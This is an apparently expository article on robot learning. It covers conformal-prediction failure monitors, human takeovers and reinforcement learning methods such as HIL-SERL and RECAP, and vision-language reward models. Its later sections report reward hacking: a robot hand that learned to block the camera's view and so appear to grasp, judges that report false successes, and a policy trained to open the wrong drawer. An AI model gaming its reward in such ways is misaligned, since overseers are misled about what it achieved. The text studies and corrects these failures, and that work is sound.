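All these monitors except the video check set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction. This method uses past results to choose a threshold with a known error rate, without assuming the scores follow a particular distribution.

Suppose engineers record 19 successful episodes, note the highest failure score in each, and are willing to interrupt 10% of successful episodes. They sort the 19 scores and set the threshold at the second highest, say 0.44. If the next successful episode resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of 20 places in the ranking. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. In general, with n successful episodes and a permitted false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score whose rank from the bottom is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

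Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 successful episodes, and 1% requires 99. Agia and colleagues had only ten for the chair, so even a threshold set at the highest of the ten scores can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Scores often rise and fall over a normal episode, for example when the gripper closes. *Foresight* therefore uses a threshold that varies with time:

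δ_t = μ_t + q·σ_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful episodes at step t, and σ_t is the typical spread of those scores. For each calibration episode, the computer finds the largest deviation from μ_t, in units of σ_t. It then chooses q so that only a fraction α of these largest deviations exceed q.

The method limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any minimum number of failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet that limit.

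The method also assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration ones. More precisely, they must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the old and new episodes wouldn't change their joint probability. Suppose new lighting raises every score by 0.1. In the example, any episode that would previously have scored above 0.34 now triggers the alarm. If six of the 19 calibration scores were above 0.34, the false alarm rate rises from 10% to about 32%, and the method doesn't detect the change. A shift that lowers the scores would instead cause the alarm to miss failures.

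Experiments show the same problem. *SAFE* exceeded the chosen false alarm rate on three of five benchmarks when tested on tasks outside its training. Xu and colleagues started their towel robot with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula on the table. Some monitors, using thresholds set under normal conditions, flagged almost every episode, including the successful ones. In simulation, however, raising a camera by 10 cm partway through made the thresholds only slightly less reliable.

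Monitors that treat unfamiliar scenes as errors are especially prone to false alarms. Agia and colleagues gave a simulated robot boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and the policy still closed 41% of them. Three monitors based on how unfamiliar the scene looked raised an alarm on every one of those successes, while the consistency check raised one on only 7%.

Engineers can recalibrate with successful episodes from the new conditions, as Xu and colleagues did, but they have to collect those episodes first. They should also recalibrate whenever they retrain the policy, because a new policy moves the robot differently, which changes the scores.

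### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a robot's cycles fail, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 10,000 cycles:

- 100 cycles fail, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
- 9,900 cycles succeed, and the monitor interrupts 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. This low rate tends not to show up in published tests because they often contain as many failures as successes. In such a test, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

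At 30 seconds a cycle, the robot would raise an alarm about every eight and a half minutes. If each alarm stops it for two minutes while someone checks, the alarms add 19.5 hours to 83 hours of work and cut output by about 19%. An operator who finds nothing wrong five times out of six will probably begin to restart the robot without looking, and will then miss the real failures too. A stopped robot can also hold up everything behind it on the line, whereas a false alarm about a coding agent may only require running its tests again.

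The monitor causes 13 minutes of stoppage for each failure it catches. That is worthwhile if the failure would have wrecked a gearbox, but not if someone would only have had to push in a cable by hand.

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be real. Conformal prediction would need at least 109 successful episodes to set a threshold for that rate. A production line can easily supply that many, but raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss more failures.

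A factory could instead require alarms from two monitors before the robot stops. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, the pair would catch 81 of the 100 failures with about 25 false alarms, and 77% of alarms would be real. Two monitors that use the same cameras are unlikely to be independent, since the same glare can cause errors in both. A camera and a force sensor would probably make a better pair. Sentinel stops the robot if either of its checks raises an alarm, which catches more failures but can add false alarms.

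Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ForkCast* that even a correct alarm does not show which repair would help, or whether any repair would work better than letting the policy continue.

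## Turning outcomes and human takeovers into a better controller

A robot that stops when its monitor raises an alarm will make the same mistake in the next episode unless training changes its policy. For that training, a person can take control and show what the robot should have done, or a program can estimate from the outcome which of the robot's own actions helped, and most recent systems use both methods.

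### Corrections from people

A policy trained only on good demonstrations has hardly any data on its own mistakes. Suppose it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and a mistake leaves it in a situation that no demonstration covers, so it stays off course until the episode ends. Over 150 steps, it spends about 11 steps off course on average. If it could recover within one step, the average would be 0.15 steps. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the time off course for a policy that cannot recover, but only doubles it for one that can.

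The standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy, with an expert making some of the decisions, and record the situations that come up.
2. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those situations.
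3. Add the answers to the data from all earlier rounds and train a new policy on everything.

In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), slightly simplified, the new policy is the one that minimises

Σ ℓ(π(s), π\*(s)), summed over every situation s in D_1 ∪ D_2 ∪ … ∪ D_k

Here D_k is the data from round k, π(s) is the policy's action, π\*(s) is the expert's, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The important change from ordinary imitation is that the data now include situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

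Ross and his colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, but with a robot arm, people struggle to name the right velocity for the hand from a recorded image. A later version, HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), therefore has an operator watch the robot and take over when it is about to fail, and the recording of the takeover becomes training data. Neuromeka added 16 seconds of similar corrections for cable insertion, except that people began from states where the policy had already failed.

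AgiBot's *SOP* (2026) shows that corrections can improve a robot's controller much more than further demonstrations. Its researchers began with a VLA that succeeded at about 57% of grocery-restocking attempts. Another 80 hours of ordinary demonstrations raised this to 61%, while three hours of practice with human takeovers raised it to 80%. As many as four robots may have practised at once during those three hours, but even 12 robot-hours would be far less than 80.

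Takeovers work best for correcting obvious mistakes. An operator is unlikely to take over because a movement is slightly slow, and a policy that copies the operator will tend to move at the operator's pace.

### Trial and error with a person ready to intervene

Reinforcement learning can make a robot faster than its human teachers, but a policy that starts from nothing may take a long time to insert its first connector by chance. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, HIL-SERL, that uses human takeovers to shorten this search. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and an image classifier that gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. One program runs the current policy on the robot while another trains on stored data and periodically sends it new parameters. Half of each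 training batch comes from demonstrations and takeovers, and the other half from all the data collected during practice.

The training program learns a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the discounted return if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. After each recorded step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for that step, s′ is the situation that followed, and a′ is the action the policy would take there. In this way the reward for finishing spreads backwards through the episode. With γ = 0.99, a situation 60 steps from success ends up with a value of about 0.55, and one 30 steps away with about 0.74. Training then makes actions with a high Q more likely, which favours quick insertions as well as successful ones.

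Luo and colleagues reported that HIL-SERL achieved a 100% success rate on every task, including inserting memory modules and fitting a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. Imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data averaged a 49.7% success rate and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this inflates the value estimates and can destabilise training. The estimates probably become too high because, in the data, bad situations then lead to successes that the policy could not have achieved from there by itself.

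In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) retrained HIL-SERL at NVIDIA and got an 88% success rate on memory insertion, averaged over five training runs. They then replaced its motion controller and let the operator correct the arm by pushing it directly instead of using a 3D mouse. The success rate rose to 98%, and across four insertion tasks the operator intervened 62% to 86% less. One trained operator, who knew which system was running, gave all the corrections, so other people might not save as much effort.

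HIL-SERL also trains a small policy from scratch for each task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training*, found that HIL-SERL learned to plug in a charger perfectly but could not learn three more varied tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard, in the one to two hours available. Their own method started from a VLA and ten demonstrations per task, and averaged 86% success across all four tasks.

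### RECAP: estimating which actions helped

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is still the default way to adapt a VLA to a new robot, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), but reinforcement learning from deployed robots has recently become practical on a large scale. The survey's example is RECAP, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues described it in *π*0.6* (November 2025), and Amin and colleagues presented it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

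RECAP begins by running the policy on a task hundreds of times. An operator takes over in some episodes, and afterwards people label each episode a success or a failure. The reward follows from that label:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 at the last step if the episode succeeded
- −C_fail, a large penalty, at the last step if it failed

The return from any point in a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. A second network, the value function V(o), learns to predict this return from the observation o, which consists of camera images and the robot's joint positions. If V(o) = −400, the network predicts about 400 more steps. The prediction is much lower when failure is likely. The network outputs a probability for each of 201 ranges of the return, and V(o) is the average return weighted by these probabilities.

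To judge an action, RECAP compares what the value function predicted before it with what happened over the next N steps. The difference is the advantage:

A = (r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_(t+N−1)) + V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t)

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's own account, gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled metal basket for the coffee) at the wrong angle. The robot fails later, when it tries to insert the portafilter, because of the bad grasp. Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps before the grasp. If the robot grasps the handle crookedly, the prediction 50 steps later is still 380, so A = −50 − 380 + 400 = −30. If it grasps the handle straight, the prediction falls to 280, and A = +70. The crooked grasp therefore gets a bad score before anything visibly fails. This works only if the training data contain enough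 crooked grasps that led to trouble.

### From advantages to a new policy

The next question is how far to change the policy in response to these scores. A standard result in reinforcement learning is

π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · exp(A(o, a) / β)

- π_ref(a | o) is the probability that the reference policy, which collected the data, takes action a after observation o.
- π̂(a | o) is the probability under the improved policy.
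- A(o, a) is the advantage of the action, measured against the reference policy's average.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the new policy stays to the old one.
- ∝ means that the results are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula comes from maximising the average advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For one observation, this quantity is

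Σ π(a) · A(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

Setting its derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) = A(a)/β + a constant, which is the formula above.

Suppose the old policy grasps the portafilter crookedly 70% of the time and straight 30% of the time, with the advantages of −30 and +70 from before. The new policy grasps it straight 76% of the time with β = 50, but only 34% of the time with β = 500. A larger β is useful because the advantages are estimates, and a small β would let a few lucky episodes change the policy drastically. The formula cannot introduce an action that the reference policy never takes, because multiplying a probability of zero by anything still gives zero. New solutions therefore have to come from randomness in the policy or from a person's demonstration.

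Some systems apply the formula almost directly, by copying every recorded action with a weight of exp(A/β). Researchers call this advantage-weighted regression, a form of weighted imitation. Yang and colleagues use a version that keeps the weights between about 0.05 and 20, so that no single action dominates.

RECAP labels each action instead of calculating these weights. If an action's advantage is above a threshold for the task, RECAP adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input, and otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, and learns how the two kinds differ. When the robot is working, the input always includes "Advantage: positive". Amin and colleagues chose this method partly because weighted imitation largely ignores the data from poor actions. On the same laundry data, weighted imitation reached a reasonable success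 rate but folded much more slowly than RECAP.

Takeover actions always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes the operator's corrections are good, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts vary in quality and that a takeover disrupts the task.

### Espresso, laundry and factory boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. Training the VLA on the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate at making double espressos and folding varied laundry, compared with the same VLA after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which they measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

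The factory task was to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, stick on a label and put the box in a crate within ten minutes. The sheets bend and stick together, so the robot sometimes picks up several and has to put the extras back. Each of two training rounds used 600 episodes without human takeovers and 360 with them, for a total of 1,920 episodes and at most 320 hours of robot time. After the first round, more of the robot's attempts succeeded, but it produced fewer boxes per hour. After the second, it produced about twice as many per hour as at the start. It then succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labelling, and most of the remaining failures came from running out of time. Physical Intelligence also shows the robot assembling 59 boxes for a chocolate maker without interruption, which is a short run by factory standards.

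In a simpler laundry experiment, the robot learned from outcome labels without takeovers. The researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted only collar-up folds as successes. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Nobody had to show it the right fold, presumably because it already produced that fold occasionally.

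People still did much of the work. They gave the initial demonstrations, judged every episode on several measures of quality, took over when needed and reset the scene between attempts. If their labels are wrong, the value function learns inaccurate estimates.

Value functions may also be harder to train for more varied jobs. AgiBot's researchers tried both takeovers and RECAP in their fleet system. Training on takeovers alone did better, with success rates of 94% to 98% across groceries, laundry and boxes. Its lead over RECAP was largest on groceries. The researchers suggest that a value function has difficulty covering so many different objects, whereas a correction shows directly what to do.

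### Practising only the hardest part

RECAP retrains a whole VLA, which takes a lot of computation when the only problem is the last few millimetres of an insertion. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) leaves the VLA fixed during practice and trains two much smaller networks on the robot itself. One adjusts the VLA's proposed movements and the other estimates how good the adjusted movements are. Both use an "RL token", a short numerical summary of what the VLA has computed about the scene. The small networks can update hundreds of times per second, which a full VLA would be far too slow to do.

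Training penalises large departures from the VLA's proposal, so the robot explores close to movements that already make sense. Training also sometimes hides the proposal from the small network to stop it from copying. An operator can also take over, as in HIL-SERL.

The company tested the method on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The method made the most precise stages up to three times faster. For the Ethernet cable, the median attempt fell from 228 time steps to 66, compared with 146 for people controlling the robot remotely. This improvement took 15 minutes of robot data, but two hours in total because of resets and other overhead.

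### Learning from contact

The systems described so far learn mainly from images and whether the task succeeded. But in a tight insertion, a jammed part can look the same as one that has gone in cleanly. In *Facet-0*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict the forces its movements will cause. This is the clearest example so far of a large robot model learning from contact.

Facet-0 receives three camera views, an instruction, the position of the robot's hand and the last ten readings of the wrench (force and torque) at the robot's wrist. It outputs 50 future movements, each paired with the predicted wrench that would follow. The robot carries out only the movements. Another network, the critic, scores the movements and predicted wrenches together.

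The critic learns from a reward that pays for each completed stage of the task, with a bonus for speed, and subtracts a contact term:

α · max(0, ‖w_t‖_φ − 1)

Here w_t is the measured wrench, φ is the current phase of the task (such as aligning or pressing), and ‖w_t‖_φ is the size of the wrench relative to what engineers allow in that phase. α sets the penalty for excess force. A wrench within the allowance adds no penalty, and one that is 30% too high adds 0.3α at each time step. The allowance has to depend on the phase because some phases need a hard push. For example, the robot's safety limit is 8 newtons while it seats a processor on its fragile pins but 35 newtons while it closes the socket.

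A clean insertion therefore receives a higher reward than a forced one, even if both succeed. The term discourages force without forbidding it, so with a small α, pushing too hard briefly could still increase the total reward if it finished the stage sooner. Deng and colleagues do not claim a guaranteed upper limit on force.

Facet-0 also changes how training selects good actions. Contact takes up little of an episode and produces little visible progress, so a single threshold would mostly select movements through free space. Facet-0 therefore ranks moments with and without contact separately and labels the best of each as positive. As in RECAP, a short tag then marks the good examples for the policy.

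The researchers tested the system on five computer-assembly tasks with gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 mm. The table gives the success rate for each task over 20 attempts. Attempts that exceeded a force limit did not count as successes.

| Version | Memory | Processor | Disk | Graphics card | Socket lever | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline (RECAP-style) | 35 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Facet-0, wrench prediction only | 15 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
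| Facet-0 with critic-guided training | 45 | 45 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 38 |
| Full Facet-0, with local practice | 95 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 50 | 82 |

The baseline is the researchers' own version of RECAP on an older Physical Intelligence model, not the company's system. The full Facet-0, which reached 82%, also has a small extra network that practises on the robot with help from human takeovers. Deng and colleagues describe no such practice for the baseline, so comparing 38% with 15% is a closer test of whether valuing contact helps. The extra network's practice accounted for more than half of the improvement from 16% to 82%.

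A separate experiment on the disk task compared critic-guided training with weighted imitation on the same recorded data. The share of attempts in which a person took over fell from 47% to 24%, and the share of detected failures that the robot resolved by itself rose from 44% to 81%. These figures are for the version without local practice and cover only one of the five tasks.

Adding force and torque readings (the wrench) as an input to the baseline's underlying model did not improve its mean success, which was 9% with the wrench and 10% without it. Removing the wrench from all of Facet-0's predictions and scores, however, reduced success on memory insertion from 95% to 45% and made the peak sideways force five times as high. Removing it from only one part of the system led to one or two fewer successes in 20, too small a difference to show which use matters most.

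### Updating in batches or continuously

RECAP collects a batch of episodes, retrains the policy and puts the new version on the robot. Amin and colleagues say they chose this approach for convenience. Batches suit large policies because people can label the outcomes between rounds, and retraining a VLA takes powerful computers. AgiBot used eight high-end graphics processors to keep one policy learning from ten robots. But Yang and colleagues point out that alternating between collection and training leaves the robot idle during training and the training computer idle during collection.

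Continuous systems collect data and train at the same time, but they usually keep the policy fixed within an episode, unlike the connector experiments described earlier. AgiBot's robots receive new parameters within seconds to tens of seconds but apply them only at a safe point, such as between episodes, so that each recording comes from one policy. In AgiBot's tests, continuous updating produced higher success rates than the batch versions of both HG-DAgger and RECAP, and often about twice the output. Training was also faster with more robots. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success at restocking, while four took 72 minutes.

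The two approaches differ most when an update makes the policy worse. With batches, engineers can test the new version before deploying it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to 90%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 430 attempts with each version. At 30 seconds an attempt, that takes about three and a half hours per version, which fits easily between weekly updates but not between updates that arrive every minute.

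When a system updates its policy continuously, an operator may notice a sudden deterioration and take over, and the correction can reach the policy within minutes. A slow decline is harder to spot because the recent success rate mixes results from many versions of the policy. If the fleet shares one policy, a bad update also reaches every robot, whereas engineers who update in batches can test each update on one robot first. Engineers can also keep training in the background while the robots run a fixed, tested copy, which delays improvements but leaves an old version to return to.

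When a robot's results get worse as it learns, it is not always clear whether engineers should go back to the old version. When Facet-0's extra network practised memory insertion, its success rate fell sharply partway through, then recovered and eventually reached 100%. RECAP's output of boxes also fell before it doubled. Going back at the first decline would have lost both improvements.

In other cases, further rounds of training make the robot perform worse. Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, used a version of RECAP to train a humanoid robot to put bags of chips on a supermarket shelf. Its success rate rose from 32% to 42% after one round, then fell to 22% after the next. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the rise could be chance, but the fall is less likely to be. They suspect that the robot's own attempts had begun to outweigh the human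 demonstrations, so that each round trained on a narrower range of behaviour. Restarting every round from the original model, as RECAP does, did not prevent the fall. They recommend keeping a fixed share of demonstrations in the training data.

Their first update also had a fault that the success rate did not reveal. The robot had been able to restock up to four bags in a row, but after the update it placed one bag and stopped. The value function assigned a higher value to the moment of completion than to the movements back to the starting position, so training discouraged the robot from returning for the next bag. Sala Sisó and colleagues found the fault because they had also counted consecutive bags. They now use a separate command to send the robot back.

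## When the outcome is judged wrongly

A robot's sensors record what happened in an episode, but training also needs a number for how good the episode was. That number comes from people's labels for each episode in RECAP and from an image classifier in HIL-SERL. If bad behaviour is labelled as good, training makes that behaviour more likely.

### Who decides whether it worked

Wan and colleagues sort the methods in their survey by the source of the judgement:

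- People watch an attempt and score it, compare it with another attempt, or take over when it goes wrong.
- Written rules check a measurement against a limit. If the rule is that the gripper must close within 0.25 m of the table, closing at 0.1 m passes with 0.15 m to spare, and closing at 0.3 m fails by 0.05 m.
- Learned models take in video and an instruction and output a score. When training uses that score as its reward, the model is a reward model.
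- Signals from inside the policy, such as its uncertainty about the next action, can also serve as a score. The *SAFE* monitor works this way.

The survey compares these sources on availability (how easily, early and often a judgement can be obtained) and credibility (how much can be learned about the task from a high score). Credibility tends to fall as availability rises. A person's verdict is close to what the task was meant to achieve, but it is slow and labour-intensive to obtain. A policy's uncertainty takes almost no computation, but it is a measure of the policy and only indirectly of the part on the bench.

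Written rules fit this pattern least well. The load cell under Neuromeka's workpiece is an easy, immediate and fairly reliable way to tell whether the cable is stuck. It works because it checks only that, and it would give the same reading for the wrong cable.

Developers often use labour-intensive judgements to train a model that judges automatically. In one method, a person watches a recording and draws a curve from 0 to 1 showing how far the task has progressed at each moment. Developers then train a reward model on a small set of these curves and use it to score a much larger collection of recordings. The more these recordings differ from the ones people scored, the less reason there is to trust the model's scores.

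People also misjudge outcomes, especially if they see only part of the scene. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp objects. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the one closer to the goal, and training favoured behaviour like that in the chosen clip. The person understood the task but had only one camera angle, from which a hand between the camera and the object looked much like a hand holding it. The robot therefore learned to put its hand there without grasping anything. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

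### Vision-language models as judges

Many developers now use a vision-language model to judge whether a robot's attempt succeeded. Such a model takes in images and text, and can in principle judge any task that someone can describe. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections. Each model received the instruction and the recording and had to decide whether the attempt had succeeded.

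The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong about a quarter of the time. The models did best when success depended on which object had moved, and worst on a collection of assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of being fully seated. Their average on the assembly tasks was 0.52, hardly better than guessing, and no model exceeded 0.60. A fully inserted peg may differ from a partly inserted one by only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace.

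When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". That matters a great deal if developers use the answers to select training data. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 insertions and 100 fail. A model that accepts 90% of the good insertions and detects 30% of the failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Developers using its answers would keep 810 good recordings and 70 bad ones, so 8% of the recordings labelled "success" would be failures, compared with 10% if they had kept every recording.

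Navasardyan and colleagues tried several improvements:

- Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome raised the best model's average from about 0.77 to 0.80, but on assembly only from 0.57 to 0.59.
- A majority vote of the three best models gained about two points for roughly three times the computing cost, and reached only 0.55 on assembly.
- More reasoning didn't help. Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones.

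Models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Models newer than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from 2025, may well do better, but they can't recover information that the camera never captured. Four of the collections include force or sound recordings, but *FailBench* did not give these to the models, so it does not show how much they would help.

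### Rewards that are too high or too flat

A wrong label does more damage in reinforcement learning than in a fixed set of recordings. The policy keeps changing to raise the score, and some of those changes lead the robot into situations that the reward model misjudges.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 tasks, most in simulation and six on a real robot. Each policy started from random movements, and its only reward was a model's estimate of progress. The researchers then compared the model's highest estimate with the robot's actual progress. In some of the failed tasks, the reward was inflated, with the model's estimate high even though the robot had made little progress. In the rest, the reward was uninformative because it stayed too low or too noisy to guide training.

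With GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models, most failures came from inflated rewards. The researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, more often failed because its rewards were uninformative. When the researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand, GPT-5's most common error was reporting a success that the images contradicted. This accounted for 42% of its failures, compared with 9% for SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as the moment a latch released. It still taught robots to succeed at least half the time on 24 of the 40 tasks, while GPT-5 did so on seven.

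An uninformative reward wastes robot time, but it is easy to notice because the robot doesn't improve. An inflated reward is worse, since the training curve rises while the robot learns something other than the task. Inflated rewards became much more frequent when Schroeder and colleagues removed realistic failed attempts from SOLE-R1's training data. They warn that even the full model doesn't replace separate safety mechanisms on a physical robot.

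Failed attempts are also central to Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained on more than a million recordings and describe in *ROBOMETER*. A failed attempt is hard to score exactly because progress may rise and fall, so Robometer also learns from pairs of recordings which one shows the task done better. Some pairs show different tasks, and Robometer should assign no progress to the recording that doesn't match the instruction.

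Training with the reward model Robometer raised a real robot arm's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to a table from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With another reward model, RoboReward, the arm reached 55%. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so part of the gap could be chance. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer had the same weakness on a different task.

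### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL, asked what a policy learns when its reward model has passed the usual tests. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. They counted a wrong-drawer failure when the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

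All the training took place in simulation. The policy began with imitation learning and then made 5,040 practice attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimate of the probability of success was used as the reward. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with a reward based on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, making 120 attempts for each row of the table.

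| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's true outcome | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. On the real arm, it nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures. Real-arm policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained with the true outcome, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The difference was consistent across training runs. The three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 9, 11 and 9 times in 40, and the three comparison policies did so 3, 5 and 4 times.

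RoboReward had a similar effect in simulation, raising the success rate by 5.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. The policy, training method and drawers were the same throughout, so the reward must have caused the difference.

In a related set of simulated attempts, Robometer's success detector accepted 73% of those that opened the right drawer and 89% of those that opened the wrong one. It could recognise a drawer opening but could not reliably tell which drawer the instruction meant. Its training on mismatched instructions had evidently not covered distinctions this fine. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training recordings in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object.

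### Why the usual checks passed

Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check whether it scores successes higher than failures and whether the policy's success rate rises during training. In this case, both results looked good.

On the starting policy's 512 simulated attempts, Robometer's ROC-AUC for separating successes from failures was 0.85. But of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts in which neither drawer opened far enough to count. Those were easy to recognise, with an ROC-AUC of 0.914. Only 72 were wrong-drawer failures, for which the ROC-AUC was 0.539, close to guessing. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

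(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.85

The success rate rose because training shifts a policy away from low-scoring attempts and towards high-scoring ones, whatever the reason for the score. The policy-improvement formula for RECAP also describes this, with the score r of a whole attempt in place of the advantage:

new share ∝ old share × exp(r / β)

The table applies it with β = 0.5. As a simplification, every attempt receives the average score for its type.

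| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(r / β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Robometer scores the right drawer slightly higher, but this makes little difference because both outcomes score far above the average of 0.32, so both become more common at the expense of the other failures. With a large β, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. The shares in the last column are close to the measured 27% and 25%, though real training also produces new behaviour that reweighting old attempts cannot predict.

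Luo and colleagues tested the rule on another simulated task, stacking a red cube on a block with a second cube nearby. Before training, they predicted that only one of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

Milder training would only slow the effect, while stronger training can make it obvious. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 preset sources of random variation, one policy's successes fell from 12 in 64 attempts to 4, while its wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer would notice that collapse. The moderate case is more worrying because successes and wrong-drawer failures increase together, which makes the problem harder to notice.

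### Putting the wrong drawer back

The researchers' fix removes the credit a robot gets for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the final state, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new frames show both drawers closed. The average score for such attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27.

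Training on these scores raised simulated success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, an increase small enough to be due to chance. On the real arm, the resulting policies succeeded in 18.3% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%, almost the same as policies trained on the true outcome. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, there were no more wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement must have come from moving them back.

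A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed because successful attempts also nudge the neighbouring drawers.

The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it offers little to a robot that learns directly on a production line. It also corrects only one kind of mistake. It does not correct the label when a robot opens the right drawer so hard that it damages the runners, because the frames still show success.

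### What a success label omits in a factory

On a production line, judging that a part has been inserted is different from judging that it is good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability, so it can miss failures that depend on them until the failures become visible.

Excess force is the clearest example, because reinforcement learning can favour it. Suppose 30% of a robot's attempts are clean insertions that take 60 steps, 10% are forced insertions that take 30 steps, and 60% run out of time after 150 steps. With a reward of 1 for success and a deduction of 0.01 per step, the returns are 0.40, 0.70 and −1.50. With β = 0.2, the formula above gives a policy that raises the success rate from 40% to nearly 100%, but also raises the share of attempts that are forced insertions from 10% to 60%. Facet-0's contact term addresses this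 by lowering the reward when force exceeds the limit.

Damage inside a part is harder to include in a reward. A connector can look fully seated with a cracked joint underneath. An electrical test may find the crack, but only if the crack already interrupts the current. Pulling a joint apart measures its strength but destroys it, so a factory can only test samples. If 1% of joints are weak, the factory has to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one weak joint.

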